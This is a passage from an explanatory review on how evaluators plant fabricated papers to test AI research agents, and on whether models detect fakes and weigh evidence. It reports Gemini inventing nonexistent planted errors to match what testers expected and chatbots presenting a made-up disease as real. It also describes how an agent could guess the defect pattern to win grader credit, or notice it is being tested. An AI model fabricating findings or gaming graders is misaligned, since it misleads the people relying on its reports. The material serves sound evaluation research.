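Both studies found that fabricated references were spread thinly across papers. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of bioRxiv papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) grew by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.17 points. So a genuine recent paper may contain one or two fabricated references, but its reference list is very rarely mostly fabricated. A planted paper whose references are all invented therefore stands out.

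Real references can also be a sign of fabrication, though a weaker one than invented references, if a model chose them from memory. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields. The real works they named were heavily cited, with a median of 359 to 1,133 citations depending on the model. A specialist on a narrow topic such as lettuce germination would also cite little-known papers.

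### How reference checkers match and where they err

Reference checkers automate these lookups. The one that Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, evaluated first uses a language model to split a reference into title, authors, journal and year. It then asks Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million papers, for the closest real papers. Each candidate gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well its title (t), authors (a) and journal (j) agree with the reference, and the total is

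S = 0.60 × t + 0.25 × a + 0.15 × j.

The checker keeps the highest total. It labels a reference "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. If it can't read the authors or the journal, it uses the title score in their place.

Suppose a reference has the exact title of a real paper on lettuce seed but lists invented authors and no journal. It scores 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, so the checker doesn't verify it. If the software fails to read the author list, the same reference scores 60 + 25 + 15 = 100 and passes.

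Neralla and colleagues ran the checker on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It wrongly verified only six. All six had titles very close to a real paper's, and the checker had extracted no authors for two of them. Across all 100, the average score was 62 for titles but only 8 for authors, so the author lists exposed the fakes most clearly. Journal scores did not distinguish the references it caught from those it missed.

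This test contained no genuine references, so it could not measure false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026) included genuine references as well in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand, found problems in 33, and ran five checkers on all 104.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
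|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged genuine references about as often as faulty ones, and every other checker flagged more than a quarter of the genuine ones. The set is small, and some of the 33 problems were wrong details rather than invented works. But Badalova and Mayr attribute the checkers' errors to misread PDFs and incomplete databases, which would affect biology papers too. HalluCiteChecker searches only arXiv and two computing databases, so it would probably fail to find most biology references.

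İlter's audit shows how much misread text can distort a result. Of 5,514 references, 939 (17%) did not match any publication closely enough. The search found something similar for 737 of these, and İlter blames garbled text from PDFs for the mismatches. Only 48 had no recognisable match. İlter's software sorted the failures by similarity score, so the split is rough.

A checker that is too strict can also raise false alarms over harmless variation. In the test set they built for *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) treat abbreviated journal names, authors' initials and "et al." as features of real references.

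A checker that wrongly flags many genuine references can still expose a paper whose references are all invented. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would flag about 29 of 30 references in such a paper and about 15 of 30 in a genuine one. If only two of the 30 were invented, it would flag about 16, and an agent could not tell that paper from a genuine one.

None of these lookups works in a closed index, but the text of a reference may still show that it is fabricated. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features of the reference text alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.88, and 0.83 on references from a model absent from its training data. However, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the labels came from Naser's matching rule. When a model with web search rechecked 75 references that the rule had labelled fabricated, it classified 8 as real. The classifier may therefore have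 partly learned to detect real references that are hard to match.

### MuninAI's test with 100 fabricated papers

Fischer and colleagues asked the agent Munin about 100 papers that don't exist, 80 identified by unregistered DOIs and 20 described only by title and claim. Munin had full web access and ran on three language models in turn. It correctly declined 98 times with Qwen3.6 and 100 times with Qwen3.8. With gpt-oss-20b it declined at least 72 times, and another 20 runs ended without an answer.

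The researchers report no case in which the agent presented a paper from its own corpus as the missing one, but they may have missed some. In 13 of the refusals with Qwen3.8, the agent also cited a real paper from the corpus, and the researchers read only four of these to see whether it was citing the paper as related work or presenting it as the missing one.

This task was also easier than judging a planted paper. The fabricated papers were not in the corpus, so the agent only had to notice that its searches found nothing. An agent that opens a planted paper has a complete document and must doubt it enough to look up its identifier.

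Munin's routine maintenance could remove a planted paper before the agent saw it. Every 15 minutes, a program looks for records that are unusually short, have conflicting metadata or can't be verified, and removes them from the searchable corpus until a person reviews them. Genuine papers can have faulty records too. An audit flagged incorrect titles in 22.4% of the records that users had uploaded, although 30 to 40% of those flags were mistakes.

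### Citations, authors, journals and dates

An agent with web access can look up a paper's citations in an index such as OpenAlex. A planted paper won't have any, but neither will a new paper or many older ones on narrow subjects.

In a closed index, the citation links between papers may be more revealing. Munin's corpus began with 3,922 records from users and grew to 68,500 when a program followed their references. Most papers in such a corpus were added because another paper cites them, so a planted paper with no links would stand out.

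Citations do not prove that a paper exists, either. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of cited works in Google Scholar that they could not link to any real publication. Citation databases also contain errors. *uCite*, a merged collection of PubMed citation data, describes a paper for which one source lists 1,645 references, 933 of them unreliable.

An agent can just as easily search for an author's other work, but finding none doesn't prove that a paper is fabricated. Every researcher has a first paper, names vary in spelling, and databases mix authors up. One major scholarly database returned the wrong authors for 3 of 16 records that Fischer and colleagues used as a check.

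In the real literature, an author's short publication record is some evidence that a paper cites non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues found that the last-named authors on such papers, who are often the senior researchers, had published fewer earlier papers than their counterparts on comparable papers, by 63% on bioRxiv and 27% in PubMed Central. Putting an established researcher's name on a planted paper would still leave a cue, because the paper would be missing from that researcher's publication list.

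An agent can check whether a paper's journal exists, whether it covers the paper's subject and whether the DOI starts with the publisher's usual prefix. In a closed index, the agent can compare the prefix with those of other papers from the same journal. İlter found 12 references whose DOIs had the prefix of ACM, a computing publisher, for papers that ACM had not published. But small regional journals may be missing from the indexes, a journal that has changed publisher may have two prefixes, and some journals accept papers on any subject.

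Publication in a well-known journal is only limited reassurance that a paper's references are real. In PubMed Central, non-existent references were most common in the lowest tenth of journals by impact and rarest in the highest tenth. Between those extremes, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

A reader can often spot impossible dates without looking anything up. A paper from 2019 can't cite a study from 2021, and a journal can't accept a manuscript before receiving it. Such mistakes are easy to make when a model writes the paper and an evaluator adds the date later. Genuine records can contain similar contradictions, because a paper's preprint, online and print versions may have different dates. *uCite* describes a real article that two databases credited with references from a later, updated version. A record like that can make a paper appear to cite work published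 after it.

### Missing figures, uniform length and file conversion

Format cues are especially useful to an agent in a closed index, because it only has to compare files.

| Cue | What the agent compares | Genuine papers that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing figures or supplements | Figures and extra files that the text mentions, against those in the corpus | Papers converted to plain text, or with supplements only on the publisher's site |
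| Uniform length | Word counts and section lengths across the corpus | Short reports, and papers from journals with strict limits |
| Leftover placeholders | The document's own text, for phrases such as "insert table here" or dummy names | Preprints and carelessly edited papers |
| Different conversion | File type, headings, line breaks, symbols and hidden file information | Scanned papers, and papers from an unusual source |

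Uniform length is noticeable only when several papers are compared. If all five planted papers are about 3,000 words long and the controls range from 2,000 to 12,000, none of the five looks odd alone. A placeholder can be spotted in a single document, but it does not prove that a study is fake. Some of the fabricated references in the NeurIPS papers listed authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and those papers had passed review by three to five experts.

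Traces of file conversion, or their absence, may be the easiest of these cues to overlook. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 61% of the arXiv papers came with their source files, and software had to extract the references of the rest from PDFs. Extraction often damages text, for example by running words together. Spaces make up 15 to 18% of the characters in ordinary English, and İlter's software set aside any reference in which they made up less than 10%. A planted paper that evaluators save directly as text has no such damage, so its clean text can give it away. Hidden file information can also expose tampering, as a leftover file name did with the swapped data in Zhang and Li's study.

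### Altered copies of real papers

Evaluators can avoid most of these cues by altering a real paper instead of inventing one. The authors, journal, references and layout are then genuine, and the only false part might be a germination rate raised from 42% to 85%. But the DOI that makes the copy look authentic also leads to the original, so an agent with web access can find the change just by comparing the two rates.

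If evaluators change a copied paper's title, authors and DOI so that agents can't use them to find the original, the copy no longer has a genuine record and is as easy to question as an invented paper. Searching for a distinctive sentence may still turn up the original.

Two versions of a paper can differ without tampering, because authors revise their results between preprint and publication and journals issue corrections. The agent has to work out which version is later and why the number changed.

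Deleting the original paper from the corpus may not stop an agent from finding it. Fischer and colleagues asked Munin 50 biology questions twice, once with the source papers in the corpus and once without them. They had to turn off web access because the agent could otherwise have fetched the missing papers through scholarly databases. At one stage the test was invalid because they had not yet removed the papers from a second index of text passages.

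The agent may also remember the original paper. Across the three models, Munin answered 79 questions correctly with the source paper present, and 5 of those correctly without it. Related papers or the model's memory could explain those five. Munin's rule that the agent must quote a supporting sentence or decline to answer probably kept the number low. Without documents or tools, the same models correctly answered 34% to 41% of a larger set of 199 multiple-choice questions, though some of those answers were lucky guesses. Larger models probably remember more.

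An agent that remembers the real germination rate can reject the altered copy without reading its methods. This is most likely with well-known studies, because many other documents repeat their results. Some of those documents may be in the corpus. If a control paper's introduction gives the original rate as 42%, the agent can detect the altered copy without remembering the rate or searching the web.

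## Do AI agents notice that a document is fake or wrong?

A cue gives a planted paper away only if the agent notices and acts on it. AI systems have a mixed record of catching fakes and errors. Chatbots have described a disease that existed only in blog posts and joke papers, but a reviewing tool has found a bug in a computer-science paper that its authors had missed for months.

### Bixonimania, a disease that doesn't exist

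In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. It supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how a language model can present a condition as an established disease because of a loose mention on the web.

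Her team mentioned the condition in blog posts in March 2024 and then put two fabricated studies on Preprints.org. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, appeared on 26 April under the invented names of Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. According to its abstract, the condition affects about 1 in 90,000 people and software can detect it from eyelid colour with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and reports a trial in which four weeks of blue light made people's eyelids pinker.

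The preprints contain plenty of signs that they are jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", and neither the author's university nor its city exists. The second preprint calls its participants "made-up" three times and thanks a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a cartoon villain, for funding. The main account of the case, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reported that at least one of the papers says outright that all of it is made up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

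*Nature* also reported that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* recounts that the AI search engine Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000. Some of the answers came from questions that used the invented name, which implies that the condition exists, and others came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other explanations before bixonimania.

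In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) described bixonimania as an emerging form of the problem and cited the second preprint. The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted it. According to the retraction notice, the editors lost confidence in the work because it had three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. Banchhor and colleagues disagree with the retraction. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April, three days after *Nature* published its feature, citing fabricated content. It has also taken down the first preprint.

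Evidently no filter reliably kept an invented disease out of the chatbots' answers. But we can't tell whether any chatbot read the jokes and accepted the papers' claims anyway, because the experiment didn't isolate which texts or cues each system had seen. The answers from April 2024 came before the second preprint was online, and the first had been up for less than a week when the month ended, so some of those answers may have relied on the blog posts alone. Even Perplexity's figure, which matches the first preprint's abstract, could have come from a March blog post titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?". A system that retrieved the second preprint later may have seen only its abstract, which doesn't mention made-up participants.

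The second preprint would be bad science even without its jokes. It defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. It reports results for skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types numbered I to VI. The abstract divides fifty participants between two groups, but a table lists fifty in each. Before the trial began, the group assigned to blue light rated its eyelids at 7 out of 10 for pinkness, compared with 4 in the other group. The first two errors are in the abstract, so a system that read only the abstract could have objected on scientific grounds.

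Chatbots have changed their answers about bixonimania. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT all said in April 2026 that it is not a real disease. The retraction and the news coverage were online by then, so these answers may reflect the coverage more than better judgement of the papers. But ChatGPT had already said in March, before *Nature*'s feature, that the disease was probably made up or fringe, while Perplexity was still calling it an emerging condition.

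### One false article at the top of the search results

A controlled experiment can establish what an agent had access to. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) used GPT-5 to write four fictional versions of the web, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites about invented laws, companies and events. The researchers discarded any question that GPT-5 could answer at least twice in four attempts without searching, which left 587 questions. Six models then answered each question ten times in each of two conditions, with up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. In the second condition, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first page of search results and kept the correct articles available.

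| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two models could not do the task in either condition, so their results can't show whether the false article had an effect. Among the others, accuracy fell by about two-thirds for o3 and by six-sevenths for GPT-4o.

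One question asked for the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a review that doesn't exist and claimed the lower figure was left over from an early draft. GPT-4o read this article, stopped searching and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including some with the correct figure, and still chose $8.7 million.

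The researchers wanted false articles without superficial giveaways, but this one's headline began "What the Treasury Doesn't Want You to Know". A careful reader would probably take that as a warning. The models ignored this helpful cue, at least in this example.

The agents also did hardly any extra checking when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page views per question without the article and 6.61 with it. People who used the same search tool on 50 of the questions were right 98% of the time without the article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable.

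Shah and Ozgur tested false articles only when they were ranked first, so they can't separate the effect of content from that of rank. Their models are also a year or more old. GPT-5.4 came out later and did just as badly on *DRNOISE*, so the weakness at least persisted after GPT-5.

The experiment is also limited as a test of scientific judgement, because the false claim usually appeared in one article and the true one in several. An agent could succeed by going with the majority, which is sensible but doesn't require judging methods. If four papers in the lettuce corpus found that soaking does nothing and only the planted one found a benefit, an agent could reject the planted paper without noticing the old seed batch. The same agent would also reject a sound paper that was the first to report a real effect.

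### Guessing the kind of error a test expects

An agent may also report a fault that isn't there. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) altered 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine. They put a spelling mistake, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain") in each paper. They then gave Gemini 3.0 Pro links to 60 of the papers and asked it to find the planted errors.

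The model found 3 of 6 errors when it received one paper at a time and 18 of 30 in two small batches. In the large-batch condition, which covered a further 48 papers, it found 4 of 144. Without reporting any difficulty, it listed phrases that appear in none of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", and gave page numbers and the supposed original wording. For one paper, it reported "disco dance" when the planted phrase was "volcano dance".

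Parekh and colleagues suggest that the model inferred what kind of answer they expected and produced it, though the documents didn't support it. This seems right, since it is hard to see why else the model would invent absurdities in the style of the planted ones.

The cause of the collapse is less clear. The model received the 48 papers in six batches of eight, but it had found 15 of 21 errors in one of the small batches, which held seven papers. One extra paper can hardly explain so large a drop, although running all six batches in a single conversation might. The model also had to fetch each paper from the web, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have failed silently. A model that received no text but answered anyway would produce this sort of list. The researchers tested only one model, with one run per condition, so the result shows that such a collapse can happen but not how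 often.

An agent in a planted-paper test could earn credit by the same kind of guessing. Suppose all five planted papers in the lettuce corpus compare seed batches of different ages. An agent that guesses the pattern can write "the groups may have differed in seed age" about any paper it wants to reject, and a lenient grader will count this as finding the defect. Varying the defects makes such guesses less useful.

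Evaluators can also require the agent to quote the faulty passage and have a program check that the quotation is in the paper. Parekh and colleagues recommend this check, which would have removed every report of a telepathic squirrel. The check doesn't catch an agent that quotes a real but harmless passage, so evaluators also need to know how often the agent makes the same accusation about control papers.

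Across the single papers and the batches of up to seven, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 spelling mistakes. The numbers are small, and "dolphin choir" accounted for 37 of the 60 absurd phrases in the scored papers, so a model that noticed it once knew what to look for in the next paper. Still, the model missed half of the reversed claims, which are much closer to scientific defects than absurd phrases are.

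### Finding real scientific errors

Real errors in published papers are harder to find, because their authors usually missed them and reviewers often did too. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 such errors from 83 papers to make a test called SPOT. Each paper's authors had acknowledged the error, which led to a correction or retraction. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the 91. The runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10.1% of the errors.

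SPOT contains few errors of the kind evaluators would plant in a biology paper. Of its 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated or manipulated images. Only nine concern statistics, mislabelled materials or experimental set-up, the categories closest to the mismatched seed batches.

Newer models do much better on part of it. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 29 equation and proof errors from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass. The Paper Assistant Tool found 89.7% using the same model, but it splits a paper into segments, applies more computation to the difficult ones and combines the reports.

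The 21% and 90% results, a year apart, are not directly comparable. The older figure covers every kind of error in SPOT, and the newer study's grader was more lenient, accepting any description logically equivalent to the known error. On equation and proof errors alone, o3 had already found 62.6% when it had four attempts. The improvement is probably real, but it is smaller than the gap between the two figures, and it isn't evidence that models have become better at detecting flawed experiments.

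Psychology is a closer match to experimental biology. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, including faults in statistics, measurement and causal reasoning. The first set was too easy to reveal differences between the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information instead of changing it. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Combined, the systems caught 93.

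The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Litvak removed from one paper the details of its advance registration and the statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but no system raised the issue. Planted papers can have the same kind of defect. If the lettuce paper gave no age for either batch of seed, it would contain no wrong sentence for the agent to find, and the agent would have to know enough about seeds to ask how old they were.

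Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones if the insertion leaves traces. *FLAWS* (2025), which presents 713 errors that language models inserted into peer-reviewed papers, lists such traces among the main problems to solve in building the set. Litvak's deletions would leave few such traces, which may be one reason they were hard to find.

High scores mean less if a system objects to everything. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in Litvak's ten papers but made 512 comments in total, and Litvak did not check whether the remaining comments were right. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open-weight models read articles from eight journals and judged that most contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 reported such errors in almost every article.

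Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that caught 60% of 90 mistakes inserted into AI research papers. In 60 unaltered published papers, it reported 316 mistakes, and manual checks confirmed 263, most of them minor. But evaluators who assume that a published control paper is sound may penalise an agent for finding a real fault in it, so they should check the controls as carefully as the planted papers.

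All these tests ask the model to look for errors. An agent that has to read dozens of papers and recommend a seed treatment will probably catch fewer. None of the tests covers models from late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which would probably catch more.

### Does a crude fake reveal the test?

An agent that reads about a grant from the Sideshow Bob Foundation could conclude that someone planted the paper and that the agent is therefore being tested. It would then have a reason to search the rest of the corpus for other planted papers, so one careless fake could make it more likely to detect the more careful ones.

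Agents can pick up traces of how a test was made, as one did from the leftover file name in Zhang and Li's study. A silly paper is weaker evidence of a test, because it could also be a prank or the work of a paper mill. When a *Hindustan Times* columnist asked ChatGPT about bixonimania about a month after *Nature*'s feature, it suggested the word was a misspelling, internet slang or a joke.

Suspicion alone may not help an agent much. Shah and Ozgur warned every agent that some articles might contain fabrications and told it to compare sources, and accuracy still collapsed. Parekh and colleagues told their model that the papers contained planted errors, and it reported some that didn't exist. But these warnings came from the researchers. An agent that became suspicious on its own, after finding a specific fake, might have better information about what to look for.

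Neither study measured how often a crude fake has this effect. Evaluators could measure it by running the agent on the same corpus with and without a crude fake and comparing the results on all the other papers. If the agent discounts more planted papers but not more controls when the fake is present, the fake has probably made it read more carefully or shown it what to look for. If it discounts more of both, it has mostly become more suspicious.

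## Do style and source labels sway how models weigh evidence?

Surface cues can also make a planted paper more convincing. Precise statistics, a technical description of methods or the name of a famous university may lead an agent to rely on a paper it would otherwise have doubted. Unlike giveaways, which raise the hit rate, these cues lower it.

Cues that give away planted papers can offset cues that make them more convincing. Suppose an agent detects the scientific defect in 25% of plainly presented planted papers but only 10% of those with impressive statistics. Of 100 planted papers, 20 carry a giveaway that the agent always catches, and the other 80 have impressive statistics. The agent discounts 20 + 0.10 × 80 = 28 papers. It would have discounted 25 without either cue, so the score looks about right even though both cues distorted it.

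### Impossible statistics in a group chat

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested how a claim's presentation changes its influence on a model, using workplace chat threads rather than scientific papers. In each trial, a model read a thread containing conflicting estimates of one quantity from a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an analyst, then gave its own estimate. The quantity was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1.

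The analyst's message came in six versions that gave the same estimate but supported it differently. In one experiment, the other three sources disagreed with the analyst, and the models named the source they would rely on most. The table shows the range across the six models.

| Support for the analyst's estimate | How often models relied most on the analyst |
|---|---|
| None | 7–36% |
| Suitable method, no statistics | 62–98% |
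| Suitable method, valid statistics | 78–100% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | 76–100% |
| Unsuitable method, no statistics | 16–64% |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | 26–78% |

The unsuitable methods were real statistical techniques, described in jargon, that did not fit the task. Most models gave them little credit. The high figures in the last two rows come from OLMo 3.1, and no other model went above 37%.

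The impossible statistics could not have come from the study the analyst described. For customer retention, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts, but a sample of that size gives an interval of roughly 73% to 77%. For advertising, the analyst compared seven regions with the campaign to seven without and reported a p-value of 0.00003. There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the test the analyst would have used can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. For the disease, the only change was to raise a correlation between wastewater and clinical data from 0.71 to 0.97, which is too high for such noisy measurements.

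In the main experiment, Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index (SPI). If y is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's and c is the average of the other sources' estimates, then

SPI = (y − c) / (a − c).

Suppose the analyst puts the disease's prevalence at 2.0% and the others put it at 9.0%, 8.5% and 8.0%, so the others' average, c, is 8.5%. If a model answers 4.6%, its SPI is (4.6 − 8.5) / (2.0 − 8.5) = 0.6, which means its answer is 60% of the way from c to the analyst's figure. An SPI of 0 means the answer equals c, and an SPI of 1 means it equals the analyst's figure.

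When the analyst was alone, a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by about 0.45 over an estimate with no support. Averaged across the models, the index was about 0.56 with valid statistics and 0.51 with impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley calculate that, compared with describing the method alone, adding impossible statistics raised the index about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Impossible statistics should have added nothing, and arguably should have counted against the analyst.

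Results differed widely between subjects, which the average doesn't show. The researchers also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over different patterns of agreement. For customer retention, Opus 4.5 gave the analyst a 60% share with either the impossible interval or no statistics, compared with 72% with valid ones. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, so these three models gave the impossible interval practically no credit. For the disease, however, Opus 4.5 gave the analyst 84% with the impossible correlation and 75% with the valid one. The impossible correlation of 0.97 just looks like a better result, while the impossible interval looks odd because it is 50 times too narrow.

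Pradhan and Goley then showed each claim to the models by itself and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the actual flaw. The models named the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of reviews. Five named the impossible correlation in 75% to 97%, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. No model named the impossible p-value in more than 23%. Most models could therefore spot the first two flaws but had failed to use that ability earlier, while they mostly lacked the ability to spot the impossible p-value.

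Models sometimes noticed the flaw in the chat and relied on the analyst anyway. In the threads about customer retention, the three Claude models questioned the impossible interval in 15% to 29% of their reasoning, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of those cases. In one trial, Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and then adopted the analyst's figure of 75%. A grader in a planted-paper test should therefore count a paper as discounted only if the agent mentions the defect and its recommendation reflects it.

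Prompts that told the models to check the numbers helped only partly. An instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered the index by 0.04 to 0.24 for impossible statistics, but also by 0.03 to 0.17 for valid ones. A checklist that named the kinds of error to look for made two of the six models rely more on impossible statistics.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts make models sceptical of all the numbers without helping them pick out the bad ones. That seems too sweeping for the stronger models. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's index fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones, and Opus 4.5's fell by 0.39 and 0.18. But the checklist is unrealistic, because whoever writes it has to know which errors are coming. The equivalent in the lettuce test would be telling the agent to compare the ages of the seed batches.

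The researchers also examined Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. A probe trained on one subject to separate suitable from unsuitable methods also worked on the others, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92. Probes could separate valid from impossible statistics when the model was given the claim alone (0.87 and 0.88), but they did little better than chance when the claim was one of four (0.52 and 0.56). This suggests that these two models usually don't detect impossible numbers when they combine several sources.

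### Recognising the better source and following it

Models can also notice which source has the better track record without acting on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested this in 13 models, using invented scenarios in which two sources contradict each other. In the main comparison, one source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it supported.

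They then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged. This technique, called a cue swap, can also help audit a test corpus. If a model always follows the better record, the swap changes its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. The effect is zero if the records don't affect its choice.

The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the effect of a different cue, whether the reports came from separate observations or a single shared one.

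| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of separate observations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

All six models could identify the better track record almost perfectly, but Qwen3.8-27B's choices did not depend on it at all, while GPT-6 Sol's depended on it completely. A model's response to one cue is also a poor guide to its response to another. GPT-5.4, for example, hardly used track records but relied heavily on whether the observations were separate. The same cue can also have different effects in different settings. Separate observations changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points in these scenarios and by 42.3 points in another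 set.

Zhang and colleagues did not define a correct choice in these scenarios, but one can work out what a good reasoner would do. Suppose exactly one of the two reports is right, the sources make mistakes independently, and nothing else favours either report. The source with the better record is then right with probability

(7/8 × 4/8) / (7/8 × 4/8 + 1/8 × 4/8) = 7/8.

The best policy is to side with that source every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. By this standard, Qwen3.8-27B was wrong to ignore a cue it had correctly identified.

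The order of the reports in the prompt also swayed some models, though it has no value as evidence. Reversing the order shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2.

These habits can change with the prompt. When the researchers restated the relevant facts at the end of the scenario, the effect on Qwen3.5-27B of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source made no further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 65.0 points with the same rule. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to the records under any version of the prompt. A system prompt that explains how to weigh evidence could change how much an agent uses provenance in a planted-paper test, so evaluators should report the prompt with the score.

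The results also mean that evaluators can't tell whether journal names influence an agent by asking it which journal is better. An agent that answers correctly may still ignore the journal when it weighs evidence, or it may base its conclusion on it.

### Official sources, repetition and familiar websites

Models can favour a source even when they know nothing of its record. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. Models also tended to favour newspapers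 with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers, but academic titles had only a weak effect.

Repetition could reverse these preferences. All 13 models preferred a social media user's table to a conflicting one from a government agency when they saw the user's table twice and the agency's once. The average shift was 30 points, or 34 when the two identical tables came from different users. But when the researchers named both users above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the agency. The models evidently responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

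Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence them reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, it cut the effect by 78–79% in Gemma 3 4B, the only model the researchers trained.

Repetition is hard to avoid in a corpus of papers. A paper usually states its main result in the abstract, the results section and the discussion, and a search tool may return all three passages. If all five planted papers in the lettuce corpus recommend soaking, the agent will see that claim even more often. It may then accept the claim because it appears so often, even if no single paper would have convinced it.

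Schuster, Gautam and Markert had good reason to use tables and fictional subjects, which removed differences in style and prior knowledge. But the models they tested, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, are now old and had to pick an answer without reasoning or searching first.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied whether agents searching the live web favoured results from particular websites. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or scholarly works, more than half of them scholarly. To separate the effect of the website from that of quality or position, they compared results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

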